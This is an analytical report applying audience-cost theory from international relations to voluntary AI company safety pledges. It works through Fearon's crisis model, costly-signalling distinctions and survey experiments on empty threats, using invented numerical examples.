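# Audience-cost theory applied to public corporate AI safety pledges

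## What audience costs are and which AI pledges are in question

Audience-cost theory is a theory from international relations of why people sometimes believe public threats and promises that nobody can enforce. Suppose a president announces that the country will use force if a neighbour invades an ally, then does nothing when the neighbour invades. Voters who would have forgiven the president for staying out of the war from the start may be angrier about the broken promise. Now suppose an AI company announces that it will hold back any model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon, then trains such a model and releases it because a competitor is about to do the same. Some people will object to the release itself. It is harder to tell whether anyone will also punish the company for breaking its promise, and whether the company fears that punishment enough to make the promise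 credible.

Companies already face such decisions. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a 244-page document on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to release the model broadly because of its skill at attacking computer systems. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that selected partners got access instead, so that defenders could prepare. Outsiders can see whether a company has withheld a finished model. A pledge, however, usually concerns a model that does not exist yet, and the company is tempted to break it only once the model has been built.

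### The penalty and its baseline

An audience cost is the extra penalty a leader or organisation faces for committing in public and then backing down, compared with acting the same way without having committed. Short definitions tend to leave out the comparison, which is fine as shorthand but incomplete. For example, *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007), which reported the first direct experimental evidence of audience costs, describes them as the domestic penalty for making a foreign threat and then backing down.

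For the AI company, write *S* for its standing with whoever is watching. Then

$$\text{audience cost} = S(\text{no pledge, release}) - S(\text{pledge, release})$$

An uproar after a broken pledge is weak evidence of an audience cost unless there is some way to estimate how strong it would have been without the pledge. In a hypothetical case, 50% of voters approve of a president who stays out of a war having said nothing, and 35% approve of one who threatened force and then stayed out. The audience cost is 15 points. The other 50 points of disapproval come from voters who wanted a war whether or not the president had threatened one. Similarly, if 30% of the public thinks well of a company that releases a dangerous model without having pledged anything, and 28% thinks well of one that had pledged not to release it, the release is very unpopular in both cases but the audience cost is two points.

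Whether a pledge changes a company's behavior also depends on how much the company would gain by breaking it. Suppose, in money terms, that a company would gain *B* by releasing a model and lose *P* whether or not it had pledged to withhold it. If it had pledged, it would lose a further *A*, the audience cost. Without a pledge, the company releases the model if *B* is greater than *P*. With one, it releases the model if *B* is greater than *P* + *A*. The pledge therefore changes the decision only when *B* falls between *P* and *P* + *A*. If *B* is lower, the company would have withheld the model anyway, and if *B* is higher, it releases the model despite the pledge. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach the same condition for governments. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they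 conclude that the penalty for breaking such a promise must exceed what even an aggressive American government would hope to gain.

Several other penalties are easily mistaken for audience costs. The most common is dislike of the policy itself. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, points out that audience-cost theories assume the public cares about consistency between what leaders say and what they do, but the public also has strong views about the action itself, whatever anyone promised. Someone who thinks all powerful models are dangerous will condemn a release whether or not it breaks a pledge, and someone who wants the best available model may welcome it either way.

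A general loss of reputation is broader than an audience cost. A company whose product leaks its customers' data loses reputation without having broken any particular commitment. Reputation can also matter before a promise is broken. Patell and Guest note that audiences may be readier to believe an actor with a record of restraint, but that this readiness does not itself bind the actor. The actor is bound by the prospect of losing that reputation if it breaks this particular promise.

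One breach can bring both a legal fine and an audience cost. A court or regulator imposes a fine under a rule that existed before the breach, and the company owes it even if nobody else minds. An audience cost arises only if people notice the breach, mind it and act on it.

### From Schelling to Fearon

The idea grew out of a Cold War problem. In 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States might answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. Carrying out such a threat would have been suicidal, so there was little reason to believe it. The economist Thomas Schelling had been studying bargaining, where a buyer who says "this is my final offer" faces a similar difficulty, because the seller knows that buyers have reason to say so whether or not it is true. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces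 how Schelling brought the solution over from economics, beginning with an article in 1956. A government that wants others to believe it should make backing out impossible or ruinous, which in Schelling's words means "to leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". This approach, called tying hands, makes a commitment believable by increasing the harm its maker would later suffer for breaking it.

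Schelling's examples of tied hands included small garrisons abroad, whose deaths would drag their country into a war, and treaties and public statements that staked a country's reputation on keeping them. The practice is much older than the theory, since Greek city-states exchanged oaths, and then hostages when oaths proved too weak. Reiter thinks Schelling's picture is historically wrong and that governments mostly try to avoid tying their hands.

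Words are the easiest of these devices to use, but their force is the most puzzling, since a leader can always go back on them. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, made "audience costs" the standard name for what gives them force. In Fearon's model of a crisis, the public at home penalizes leaders who back down, and the penalty grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Fearon inferred that democracies, whose leaders answer to stronger domestic audiences, should be less likely to back down and so better at showing other governments their real intentions.

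### Tied hands, sunk costs and cheap talk

Audience costs are one of several ways to make a statement costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. The sender of a sunk-cost signal tries to make a commitment believable by incurring a cost up front, whatever happens later. The standard example is mobilising an army, which costs money even if the crisis ends peacefully. The expense doesn't stop the government from backing down afterwards, but it may persuade others because a bluffing government would probably not have spent the money.

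In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek pointed out that Fearon's distinction combines two questions: when the sender incurs the cost, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Each has two possible answers, which makes four kinds of cost, so Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

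| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only on breaking the commitment | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | At once | No | Investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At once | Yes: the sender recovers some of it by keeping the commitment | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

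Real signals usually combine sunk costs with tied hands. Mobilising an army in public costs money and also creates an audience that will notice if the army stands down. Similarly, a company that builds a testing laboratory has sunk the cost of the building, and if it announces that no model will leave the laboratory without passing, it has also tried to tie its hands. The laboratory costs the same whether or not the company respects the test results, so an insincere company might build one too if looking careful were profitable enough. Patell and Guest make this objection about governments: one that planned to exploit its advantage later would gladly accept an initial expense to seem harmless.

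Quek also ran experiments on whether people believe such signals. Tied-hands, sunk and instalment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs also helped when they were low. If AI companies' audiences react in the same way, a pledge that would be slightly embarrassing to break is no more credible than one that could be broken without consequence.

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or break without penalty. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell 1987) describes it as costless, nonbinding and unverifiable, and shows that it can still be useful. When a market has room for only one firm, potential entrants can partly settle who will enter by talking, though never completely if their interests conflict even slightly. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) argues that such talk can sometimes be believed but does not generally lead to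 good outcomes. A pledge can therefore be cheap talk and still be true. A company that would lose customers by releasing an unsafe model can truthfully say that it will not release one, but the statement does nothing to hold the company to its word if its interests change.

A pledge's wording does not show whether it ties hands or is cheap talk, because that depends on what would happen to the speaker who broke it. The CSET brief classifies public commitments to test models as tying hands, which assumes that an audience would notice a missed test and punish the company. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, does not assume this and argues that AI developers' explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. They come to signal it only where the developers who make them reliably behave accordingly. Rosenstock has the better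 starting point, because a public statement ties hands only if an audience exists and is willing to punish.

### Where companies make their pledges

In this report, a pledge is a public statement by an AI company or its leader that the company will or will not do something for the sake of safety. The statement carries no legal duty when it is made. Companies make these pledges in three settings.

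The most ceremonial pledges are those made at summits or brokered by governments. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments, which sixteen companies eventually made. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists safety research, public reporting and information sharing between companies among their contents. At the 2024 Seoul summit sixteen companies went further, as *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes. They agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable unless mitigated, and to publish their policies by the Paris summit of February 2025.

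Testimony to legislators is more personal, because a chief executive makes the pledge on the record and opponents can quote it back years later.

Most of the detail about the pledges is in company announcements and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these documents rest largely on "if-then commitments", in which the company commits to a stated response if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold.

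### Why disapproval might have to do the work

Companies have strong reasons to neglect such promises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds the same weakness in the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the company frameworks: safety costs money that rivals can avoid spending, so when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow. Government has not always countered this pressure. In January 2025, a US executive order revoked federal safety requirements set by the previous administration. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes compliance with voluntary commitments as uneven and reports growing public suspicion of "safety-washing", or talk of safety meant mainly to make a company look good.

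When no law compels a company to keep a pledge, few things could hold it to its word, and public disapproval is one of the most important. How much weight a regulator or a rival can give such a pledge therefore depends on whether the disapproval is real and how large it is. If audience costs are negligible, they have little reason to rely on promises signed at a summit. Patell and Guest question whether American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the United States stood to gain. Customers are in much the same position when a broken pledge gets them a better model.

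AI policy writers have considered relying on public pressure before. In 2023, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that whenever one company's model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, that company should stop work on it and on similar models, and other developers should stop comparable work, until they had adequate safeguards. The paper described four versions. One relied on public pressure alone, with whistleblowers as the only monitors. The others added a contract with financial penalties, a shared auditor, or a legal duty to pause. Alaga and Schuett preferred any of the others to public pressure, which they regarded as a stopgap. They thought that money, prestige and national interest might easily outweigh it, and that developers who ran their own tests could arrange to pass them.

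Alaga and Schuett's public-pressure version, as first described, involved no audience costs, because the companies in it promised nothing. The pressure would have come from people who thought a pause was right. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. An audience cost could arise only in a variation they mention in passing, in which a company publishes a blog post committing to test its models and to pause if the results are bad. The closest example they could find at the time was a Google DeepMind post, which did not explicitly commit the company to pausing and set no thresholds, so it would have been hard to show that the company had broken it.

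## Fearon's model of how public commitments bind leaders

Google DeepMind's early post did not give exact thresholds. If a company published them, a breach would be easy to prove, but the company might still decide that the breach was worth the consequences. The standard way to analyse that decision comes from the game in Fearon's 1994 article. The game is about war, but its central comparison applies to companies almost unchanged.

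### The crisis game

Two states want the same strip of territory and only one can have it. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates Fearon's rules. The territory is worth *v* to whichever state gets it. At every moment each state can attack, quit or escalate, and escalating just means holding out in public a little longer. If one state quits, the other takes the territory. If either attacks before the other has quit, there is a war, which leaves each state worse off by *w* than if the dispute had never arisen. (*w* is the cost of fighting minus whatever the state could expect to win by it, and it can differ between the two.)

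A state that quits on the first day loses only its chance at the territory, but one that quits after *t* weeks also incurs an audience cost. In the simplest version of the game, this cost is *c* times *t*, where *c* is how fast its public's displeasure grows. Holding out has no cost unless the state later quits.

So at any moment a state that must either fight or quit compares a loss of *w* with a loss of *ct*, and it prefers to fight once

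$$ct > w, \quad \text{that is, once} \quad t > \frac{w}{c}$$

In an invented example, either state would lose 6 by going to war. Audience costs grow by 2 a week in state 1 and by 1 a week in state 2. On the first day, quitting carries no audience costs, so both states would rather quit than fight. After three weeks, state 1 would lose 6 by quitting, and from then on it would rather fight. State 2 reaches the same point after six weeks. Neither war nor the territory has become more attractive. Each state reaches a point of no return only because its audience costs have grown.

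Suppose both states know all these numbers and reason backwards. If the crisis lasts three weeks, state 2 knows that state 1 will never quit. State 2 then quits immediately and loses 3, because it would lose more by quitting later and 6 by fighting. But it would have lost nothing by quitting on the first day, so waiting would make sense only if state 1 might quit first. State 1 won't, because it only has to last three weeks to win. State 2 therefore quits on the first day, and state 1 gets the territory without losing anything. Özyurt proves this for the case in which everyone knows that neither side is determined to stand firm no matter what.

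If two states are equally strong and want a territory equally, State 1 wins if its leader would suffer more from backing down. Fearon concluded that once a crisis has begun, relative audience costs directly affect who gives way, while publicly observable military strength and interests do not. This is because governments can see each other's armies beforehand. An obviously outmatched government would probably have stayed out of the crisis, so those that enter have already taken the visible facts into account.

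### What the other side learns

If governments knew everything about each other, the loser would quit immediately and there would be no real crisis. In Fearon's full game, each state knows its own cost of war but not its rival's. A state with a low cost never quits, while one with a high cost may hold out for a while in the hope that the other side quits first. More high-cost states drop out as the crisis continues, so a state that is still holding out is more likely to be willing to fight. Escalation is informative because the audience costs a bluffing state would face for backing down grow the longer it holds out.

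Özyurt works out the rate of dropping out for a variant of the game. Each state is either resolved, meaning that it never quits, or flexible, meaning that it quits when that pays. Consider a flexible state 1 deciding whether to wait one more moment. If it waits, state 2 might quit and hand over the territory, but if state 2 doesn't, state 1's own audience cost has gone up slightly. For state 1 to be indifferent between waiting and quitting, state 2 must be quitting at a rate of

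$$\frac{c_1}{v + c_1 t}$$

where $c_1$ is the growth of state 1's audience cost. State 1's quitting rate has the same form with $c_2$ in place of $c_1$. If the territory is worth 10 and the other invented numbers stay as they were, state 2 starts by quitting at a rate of 0.2 a week and state 1 at a rate of 0.1. By the third week the rates have fallen to 0.125 and about 0.08. Each state's rate depends on its rival's audience cost, which is odd at first sight. State 1 has more to lose by waiting, so it would wait only against an opponent that was quitting fairly fast.

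This complicates the claim that high audience costs are an advantage. Because state 2 quits faster, state 1 has more reason to think state 2 is the resolved kind if it hasn't quit after a few weeks, so state 2 builds a reputation for resolve more quickly. Whether that reputation outweighs state 1's larger audience costs depends on how likely each state was to be resolved at the outset. With the same numbers and a 10% chance that each state is resolved, Özyurt's formulas have state 2 quitting at the very start 84% of the time, much as Fearon would predict. With an 80% chance, the advantage shifts to state 2, which never quits at the very start, while state 1 does so 10% of the time. Özyurt concludes that a faster-growing audience cost can hurt a leader when the territory is worth little compared with the cost of war, or when both sides already look stubborn, but that a higher fixed level of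 audience cost always helps.

### What Fearon assumed

Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, reduces the original argument to five premises. Backing down costs a leader something beyond the loss of the prize. This cost grows as the crisis escalates. It can grow until war is preferable to a concession. The leader has no other way to put pressure on the opponent. The pressure does not make it costlier for the opponent to concede. If all five hold, escalation can commit a government to fight, and the risk of war discourages bluffing.

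Fearon assumed the first three premises rather than deriving them. He justified them by arguing that political opponents at home would punish a leader for the country's loss of credibility or honour. Slantchev thinks it surprisingly hard to build a model in which voters, opponents and leaders all pursue their own interests and the punishment still happens. By the time a leader has backed down, the territory is already lost, and voters who remove an otherwise good leader may only be hurting themselves. Slantchev also doubts that audience costs often grow large enough to make a government prefer war. Even the best-known conclusion, that democracies are more credible than autocracies, does not follow from the game without the further assumption that democratic publics punish more, which Fearon called a "plausible working hypothesis".

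These gaps are serious, but they also let the model apply to other settings. As Slantchev points out, its conclusions hold regardless of what produces the cost. If a chief executive would suffer for breaking a promise, the logic applies even if the penalty comes from senior researchers resigning rather than from an election.

In a longer draft titled *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev suggests another source for the penalty. A leader who spends months telling the public that a territory is vital may convince them. If the leader then backs down, voters are angry about losing the territory and care little about the broken commitment. Slantchev knows of no other explanation for why the cost should grow during a crisis. An AI company could incur the same kind of penalty by explaining at length how dangerous a certain kind of model would be, then releasing one. The extra disapproval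 would be an audience cost, because the company would have avoided it by keeping quiet. But none of it would be an inconsistency cost, which is the part of an audience cost that comes from disapproval of saying one thing and doing another.

### Why tying hands beats sinking costs

In Fearon's 1994 game, the cost of backing down grows automatically. His 1997 article lets leaders choose between tying their hands and sinking costs. A sunk cost, in Fearon's definition as Quek quotes it, does not "affect the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing". Suppose defending an ally would cost a government 6 and abandoning it would cost nothing. If the government first spends 6 on mobilising its army, its total cost is 12 if it defends the ally and 6 if it abandons it, so it still prefers to abandon the ally by the same margin. If it instead ties its hands by creating an audience cost of 7, defending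 costs 6 and abandoning costs 7, so it defends. The audience cost changes what the government wants to do, while the money spent on mobilising can only be evidence of what it already wanted.

In Fearon's 1997 article, leaders in equilibrium never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. This is because a leader whose audience cost is large enough to convince a rival will usually now carry out the threat, and so never incurs that cost. But tying hands carries a greater risk of war, since a rival may challenge anyway and the leader can no longer avoid fighting.

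Fearon admitted that it was a puzzle why real leaders sometimes seem to bluff. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible in a model where mobilising an army both costs money and improves the chance of winning. Mobilising binds a government by making fighting less bad, whereas an audience cost makes retreat worse. A company could likewise make a pledge easier to keep by finding another source of income, such as selling a restricted version of a model to vetted customers. That would lower the gain from a full release even if no audience cared about the pledge.

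### The company version

For a government, carrying out a threat means fighting, at a cost of *w*. For a company, keeping a pledge to withhold a model means giving up whatever the release would have brought in. Write *G* for that gain, net of what the release would cost the company even without a pledge (*B* − *P* in the earlier notation). The company keeps its pledge only if

$$A > G$$

This is the government's choice between fighting and quitting with the labels changed.

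Suppose, as an invented example, that the gain from releasing a model is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across many models and market conditions, and that breaking a pledge carries a modest audience cost of 2. The company would always release without a pledge, but with one it withholds the model whenever the gain is below 2, which is a fifth of the cases. In the other four fifths, it breaks the pledge because the gain exceeds the audience cost.

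The pledge changes even fewer decisions if the gains are larger. If they range from 0 to 20, it changes a tenth of decisions. If every gain rises by 3, so that they range from 3 to 13, it changes none, although the audience is just as angry as before.

If people notice a breach only half the time, a company that decides by expected value treats an audience cost of 2 as if it were 1.

| Gain from release | Decisions the pledge changes if people always notice a breach | If they notice half the time |
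|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 10 | 20% | 10% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 20 | 10% | 5% |
| Evenly spread from 3 to 13 | 0% | 0% |

The right-hand column may be too generous. If people also fail to notice the release itself, as they might when a company uses a dangerous model only internally, the company escapes the disapproval it would have faced even without a pledge, so *G* also rises. But people who discover a concealed breach may be angrier than if the company had admitted it, which would raise *A*.

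In Fearon's game, the cost of war stays the same while the audience cost grows, so commitments become more binding over time. A company's gain from release can also grow, because its models get better and its rivals catch up. Suppose the audience cost starts at 2 and rises by 1 each year as the company repeats its promise, while the gain starts at 1 and doubles every year. After one year, the audience cost is 3 and the gain is 2, so the company keeps its pledge. After two years, both are 4. After three years, the audience cost is 5 and the gain is 8, so the company releases. A pledge that was sincere and binding when made can therefore fail later even if no one at the company has changed their mind about safety.

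So far the example has taken the pledge as given. A company that already knows how much it would gain from releasing a model will pledge only if pledging brings some benefit, such as friendlier regulators or easier hiring. Suppose this goodwill is worth 1, that the company keeps it even after breaking its word, and that the audience cost is still 2. A company that pledges and then releases ends up 1 worse off than if it had released without pledging, so no company makes a pledge it intends to break. Companies with gains below 1 pledge and withhold their models, and the rest make no pledge. Everyone can trust the pledges, but only a tenth of companies make them.

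If the goodwill is instead worth 3, a company that pledges and then releases ends up 1 better off than if it had stayed silent. Every company therefore pledges, and four out of five break the pledge. An outsider deciding how far to trust a pledge would therefore want to know what the company gained by making it as well as what it would lose by breaking it. Audiences would presumably give less goodwill after seeing enough broken pledges, though that might take quite a few.

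### The premises

Six things must be true for a pledge to change what a company does and for others to be able to rely on it.

1. The commitment is clear. If a company promises to withhold models that pose "unacceptable" risk and decides for itself what is unacceptable, it can release almost anything without admitting to a breach.

2. People see the breach. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that the theory tacitly relies on a free press, since otherwise the public has no reliable way to learn how a leader's policy turned out. A newspaper can report that an army has stayed at home. It is much harder for one to report that a company skipped a test on an unreleased model.

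3. The audience minds the inconsistency itself. People who object only to the release would have objected anyway. Survey experiments on empty threats bear on this most directly. A company that talks its audience into fearing a model could pay an audience cost even if this premise failed, but it would owe that cost to its arguments and not to its promise.

4. The audience can punish. Anger has to reach the company as lost staff, lost sales, lost votes on its board or something else it cares about, and some audiences have far more power to do this than others.

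5. The leader foresees the punishment. A chief executive who wrongly expects everyone to shrug will break the pledge and be surprised. The audience cost would then be real and would have prevented nothing.

6. Those relying on the promise know all this. A rival laboratory that slows down because of a competitor's pledge is betting on the competitor's fear of its audience. If the fear exists but the rival can't tell, the competitor will keep its pledge and the rival will race ahead regardless.

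The first five premises are enough for a pledge to restrain the company that makes it, but the sixth is needed for the pledge to reassure anyone else. The premises can also fail partially, and partial failures multiply. Suppose three conditions each have an even chance of holding: the wording is clear enough to show that the company broke its pledge, someone notices, and those who notice can do something about it. The expected audience cost then falls from 2 to an eighth of that, 0.25, and the pledge in the original example changes one decision in forty.

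### Where the analogy strains

In Fearon's game, a leader makes a threat, a foreign government has to decide whether to believe it, and voters at home can punish the leader for backing down. The foreign government can watch the voters and judge whether they would forgive a retreat. The voters needn't believe the threat or be in any danger from it.

A company often makes its pledge to the same people who would have to punish it for breaking that pledge. If a company promises its customers that it will hold back dangerous models, the customers must decide whether to believe the promise, and they are also the ones who would have to leave if the company broke it. Each customer can reasonably trust the company only if they expect enough other customers to leave after a breach. Customers who trust the company for this reason may feel less need to check on it, which makes a breach easier to miss.

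However, customers may resent a company's broken pledge more than voters resent a president who backs down from a threat against a foreign power, because the pledge was made to them. It is unclear whether they would resent it enough to give up a better product. The three-party structure of Fearon's model returns when one laboratory promises a rival that it will slow down and the public watches. The rival, like the foreign government in the model, can then ask whether the public would punish the laboratory for breaking its promise.

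Companies also stand to gain less than Fearon's leaders by holding firm. In Fearon's game, a leader who holds firm may get the territory because the rival gives up, which is why Fearon thought leaders would want to be able to generate large audience costs. A company that keeps a pledge to withhold a model forgoes revenue and can hope only for goodwill, lighter regulation or restraint by others. If its rivals would release their own models anyway, the company has little reason to want a binding pledge and good reason to look for wording that would still let it release the model.

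A leader also usually breaks a threat by failing to act, while a company breaks a pledge of restraint by doing something it promised not to do. An audience might judge the company more harshly, or might forgive it if the action turned out well. Fearon's model doesn't predict which, because it assumes a cost of backing down rather than deriving it from how audiences judge broken commitments.

### When both sides tie their hands

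Audience costs can do harm even where they are large. In *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005), Leventoğlu and Tarar studied negotiators who publicly announce what they will insist on. A negotiator who does this alone gains leverage, because the other side knows that conceding would now embarrass that negotiator. When both do it, their demands add up to more than there is to share, and both would be better off if they could agree to keep quiet.

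The structure is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by choosing one course whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had chosen it. In an invented example, two negotiators have 10 to divide. If neither makes a public demand, they get 5 each. If only one does, that one gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both do, they still split the 10 evenly, but each loses 1 because it has to explain to an angry public why it settled for less than it had promised, so they finish with 4 each. Making the demand is still the better choice for each negotiator, since it brings 7 instead of 5 if the other makes no demand, and 4 instead of 3 if the other does.

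Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009) showed in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* that when both governments use public commitments for leverage, the result can be war, not just an embarrassing compromise, even if neither is uncertain about the other. In that case, the commitments convey no information and only narrow the range of possible deals.

Slantchev gives the example of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, who kept his border negotiations with China secret for years, until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. The outcry led his government to refuse the concessions China wanted and to try to push back a stronger army. China concluded that Nehru could no longer compromise, and attacked in 1962. Slantchev thinks the two governments might have settled the dispute in private. A public threat can also trap the government it is aimed at. In 1755, visible British troop movements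 made it harder for both the British and the French to back down. This contradicts the premise that pressure does not make it harder for the opponent to concede, and it gives leaders a reason to make some threats in private.

Ordinary pledges of restraint are safer in this respect. If two AI companies each promise to withhold dangerous models, both can keep their promises. Promises that depend on what the other company does are riskier. If each company tells its investors that it will never slow down before its competitor does, neither can go first without breaking its word. A large audience cost would then keep both racing, even if both privately wanted to slow down.

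## Survey experiments on leaders who make empty threats

Fearon's model and the company version both assume that the public punishes leaders who back down. History is a poor guide to whether people do this, because when a president makes a threat, nobody can see how voters would have judged the same president in the same crisis without it.

The historical cases are also a biased sample, because leaders choose when to back down. Suppose backing down would lower a president's approval by 5 points in half of all crises and by 30 points in the other half. Presidents who can tell which kind of crisis they are in will back down only in the first kind, because a 30-point loss would deter them. A historian who averages the recorded cases will therefore find a loss of 5 points, although the average across all crises is 17.5. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011)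 give this selection problem as a reason for using experiments.

In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a short story about a crisis, varying whether the president makes a threat. They give each respondent one version at random and ask what the respondent thinks of the president. The groups are alike on average, so if one group judges the president more harshly, the likely reason is the difference between the stories. Researchers can also ask about blunders that a sensible president would avoid.

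### The basic comparison

In experiments embedded in American opinion surveys, Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions and throughout the population. They were especially clear among politically active citizens, which should worry a president more than the average effect alone, because these citizens are the most likely to act on their disapproval.

Audience costs also rose with the level of escalation, as Fearon had assumed, but Trager and Vavreck point out that in Tomz's experiments the increase appeared only once American forces had started fighting. Adding a display of force to a verbal threat before any fighting made no detectable difference. This result fits Fearon's model poorly, because leaders in his game raise their audience costs step by step while still at peace.

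Trager and Vavreck based their experiments on Tomz's design and ran the first in late 2006 with 10,400 Americans. Each respondent read a story in which a foreign government massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour and then invaded, and the United States did not use force. The president was a Democrat or a Republican, and the opposition in Congress either supported or sharply criticised the decision. The stories differed mainly in what the president had said beforehand. In some, the president had said the United States would stay out. In others, the president had said it would "not tolerate" the invasion, or that the American military would protect the smaller country.

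| What the president had said | Approve | Neither | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | 40% | 34% | 25% |
| The US will not tolerate the invasion | 25% | 29% | 46% |
| The US military will protect the smaller country | 16% | 23% | 61% |

The audience cost of the specific threat is

$$40 - 16 = 24 \text{ points of approval}$$

and the audience cost of the vague one is 40 − 25, or 15 points. The smaller country met the same fate in each case, so these differences are due to the president's words. Sampling error is about four or five points either way, which is small enough to be confident that the specific threat cost more.

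The size of an audience cost depends partly on what researchers count. If they count people who disapprove, the audience cost of the specific threat is 36 points instead of 24, because many respondents who would have been neutral about a president who stayed out turned against one who broke a promise. A politician who needs votes may be hurt both by losing supporters and by annoying neutral voters, but a company that sells subscriptions may lose less when a neutral person becomes hostile, because that person was perhaps never going to be a customer.

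Tomz had not found a way for presidents to control their audience costs before any fighting starts, but the difference between the two threats suggests that they can do so by choosing how specific to be. The difference also supports the idea that a commitment must be clear to bind. A company that promises to withhold models posing "unacceptable" risk resembles the president who said the US would not tolerate an invasion, and can expect a smaller penalty than a company that names a test and a score. But the president still lost 15 points for not following through on the vague threat. Respondents could see that the invasion had gone ahead and that the president had tolerated it, while someone reading about a newly released model can't tell as easily whether its risk was unacceptable.

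In the baseline group, the president who stayed out had announced this in advance, so respondents were judging a leader who had kept their word. If people give some credit for that, 40% is higher than the approval of a president who had said nothing, and the 24 points include both a penalty for breaking one's word and the loss of a reward for keeping it. The equivalent baseline for an AI pledge would be a company that announced it would release a dangerous model and then did. People might admire its candour or dislike its recklessness.

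### Backing down compared with losing a war

A president might back down despite the 24-point penalty, because voters may dislike carrying out the threat even more. In a second experiment, with 2,500 people in October 2008, Trager and Vavreck measured approval at every possible end of the crisis. In some versions, the threat worked and the foreign government withdrew. In others, the president sent the military, and more than 4,000 American soldiers died in a year-long campaign that either drove the invaders out or failed to.

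| How the crisis ended | Approve |
|---|---|
| The president stayed out | 35% |
| The president threatened, then backed down | 24% |
| The president threatened, fought and failed | 40% |
| The president threatened, fought and succeeded | 55% |

Approval was highest when the foreign government gave way, though not reliably higher than after a successful war. For a president who had promised to protect the smaller country, approval was 16 points higher after losing 4,000 soldiers in a failed war than after breaking the promise. Trager and Vavreck conclude that a specific threat ties a president's hands firmly, since even a president who expects to lose has a political reason to fight. This supports Slantchev's third premise, that audience costs can grow until war is preferable to a concession, though Slantchev himself doubted that this was often true.

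However, only 11 of the 16 points came from the broken promise. Those 11 points (35 − 24) were the audience cost in this experiment. The other five are the gap between staying out and fighting a losing war after a threat. That gap was not statistically significant, so respondents may have been indifferent between the two, although standard models of crises assume that staying out is clearly better. When the war was successful, the president gained 31 points by fighting instead of backing down, of which 11 were the audience cost and 20 came from the popularity of winning. Respondents were willing to support the military action that the president had promised, so their policy preference and their dislike of inconsistency both favored fighting.

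An AI company's customers may object to a broken pledge but still prefer the action that breaks it. Suppose 60% of customers approve of a company that releases a powerful model without having made a pledge, and 45% approve of one that withholds it. If breaking a pledge lowers approval by 11 points, as in Trager and Vavreck's experiment, a company that pledges to withhold the model and then releases it still has 49% approval, four points more than if it had kept its pledge.

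### Inconsistency and belligerence

The subtraction also does not show what people are punishing, because a president who threatens and backs down has both made a threat and broken it, while a president who stays out has done neither. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that audiences can punish leaders for either act. They call disapproval of threatening force at all a belligerence cost, and distinguish it from the traditional penalty for inconsistency.

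A third group of respondents, who read about a president who threatens and follows through, makes it possible to separate the two. Write *S* for approval of the president who stays out, *F* for approval of the one who follows through and *D* for approval of the one who backs down. Then

$$S - D = (S - F) + (F - D)$$

The left side is the audience cost. The first bracket is the belligerence cost, because it compares two consistent presidents, only one of whom made a threat. The second is the inconsistency cost, because both of its presidents made the threat but only one abandoned it.

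Suppose 50% of respondents approve of a leader who stays out, 45% approve of one who follows through on a threat, and 35% approve of one who backs down. The audience cost of 15 points then consists of five points for belligerence and ten for inconsistency. Different groups can have the same total but split it very differently between the two.

| | Stays out | Follows through | Backs down | Belligerence cost | Inconsistency cost | Audience cost |
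|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doves | 60% | 47% | 45% | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Hawks | 40% | 50% | 25% | −10 | 25 | 15 |

The doves dislike the threat but hardly care whether the president carries it out. The hawks like the threat, so their belligerence cost is negative, but they strongly disapprove when the president doesn't follow through. An experiment with only the usual two conditions would report a 15-point audience cost for both doves and hawks.

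The formula does not perfectly separate belligerence costs from inconsistency costs, because following through on a military threat means fighting, and people have views about wars. With Trager and Vavreck's figures, it gives a belligerence cost of −5 and an inconsistency cost of 16 if the war fails, but −20 and 31 if it succeeds. The war's outcome can't change how much people disliked the original threat, but the formula counts approval of a victory as approval of the threat. The results therefore depend on which outcome the researchers choose for the scenario.

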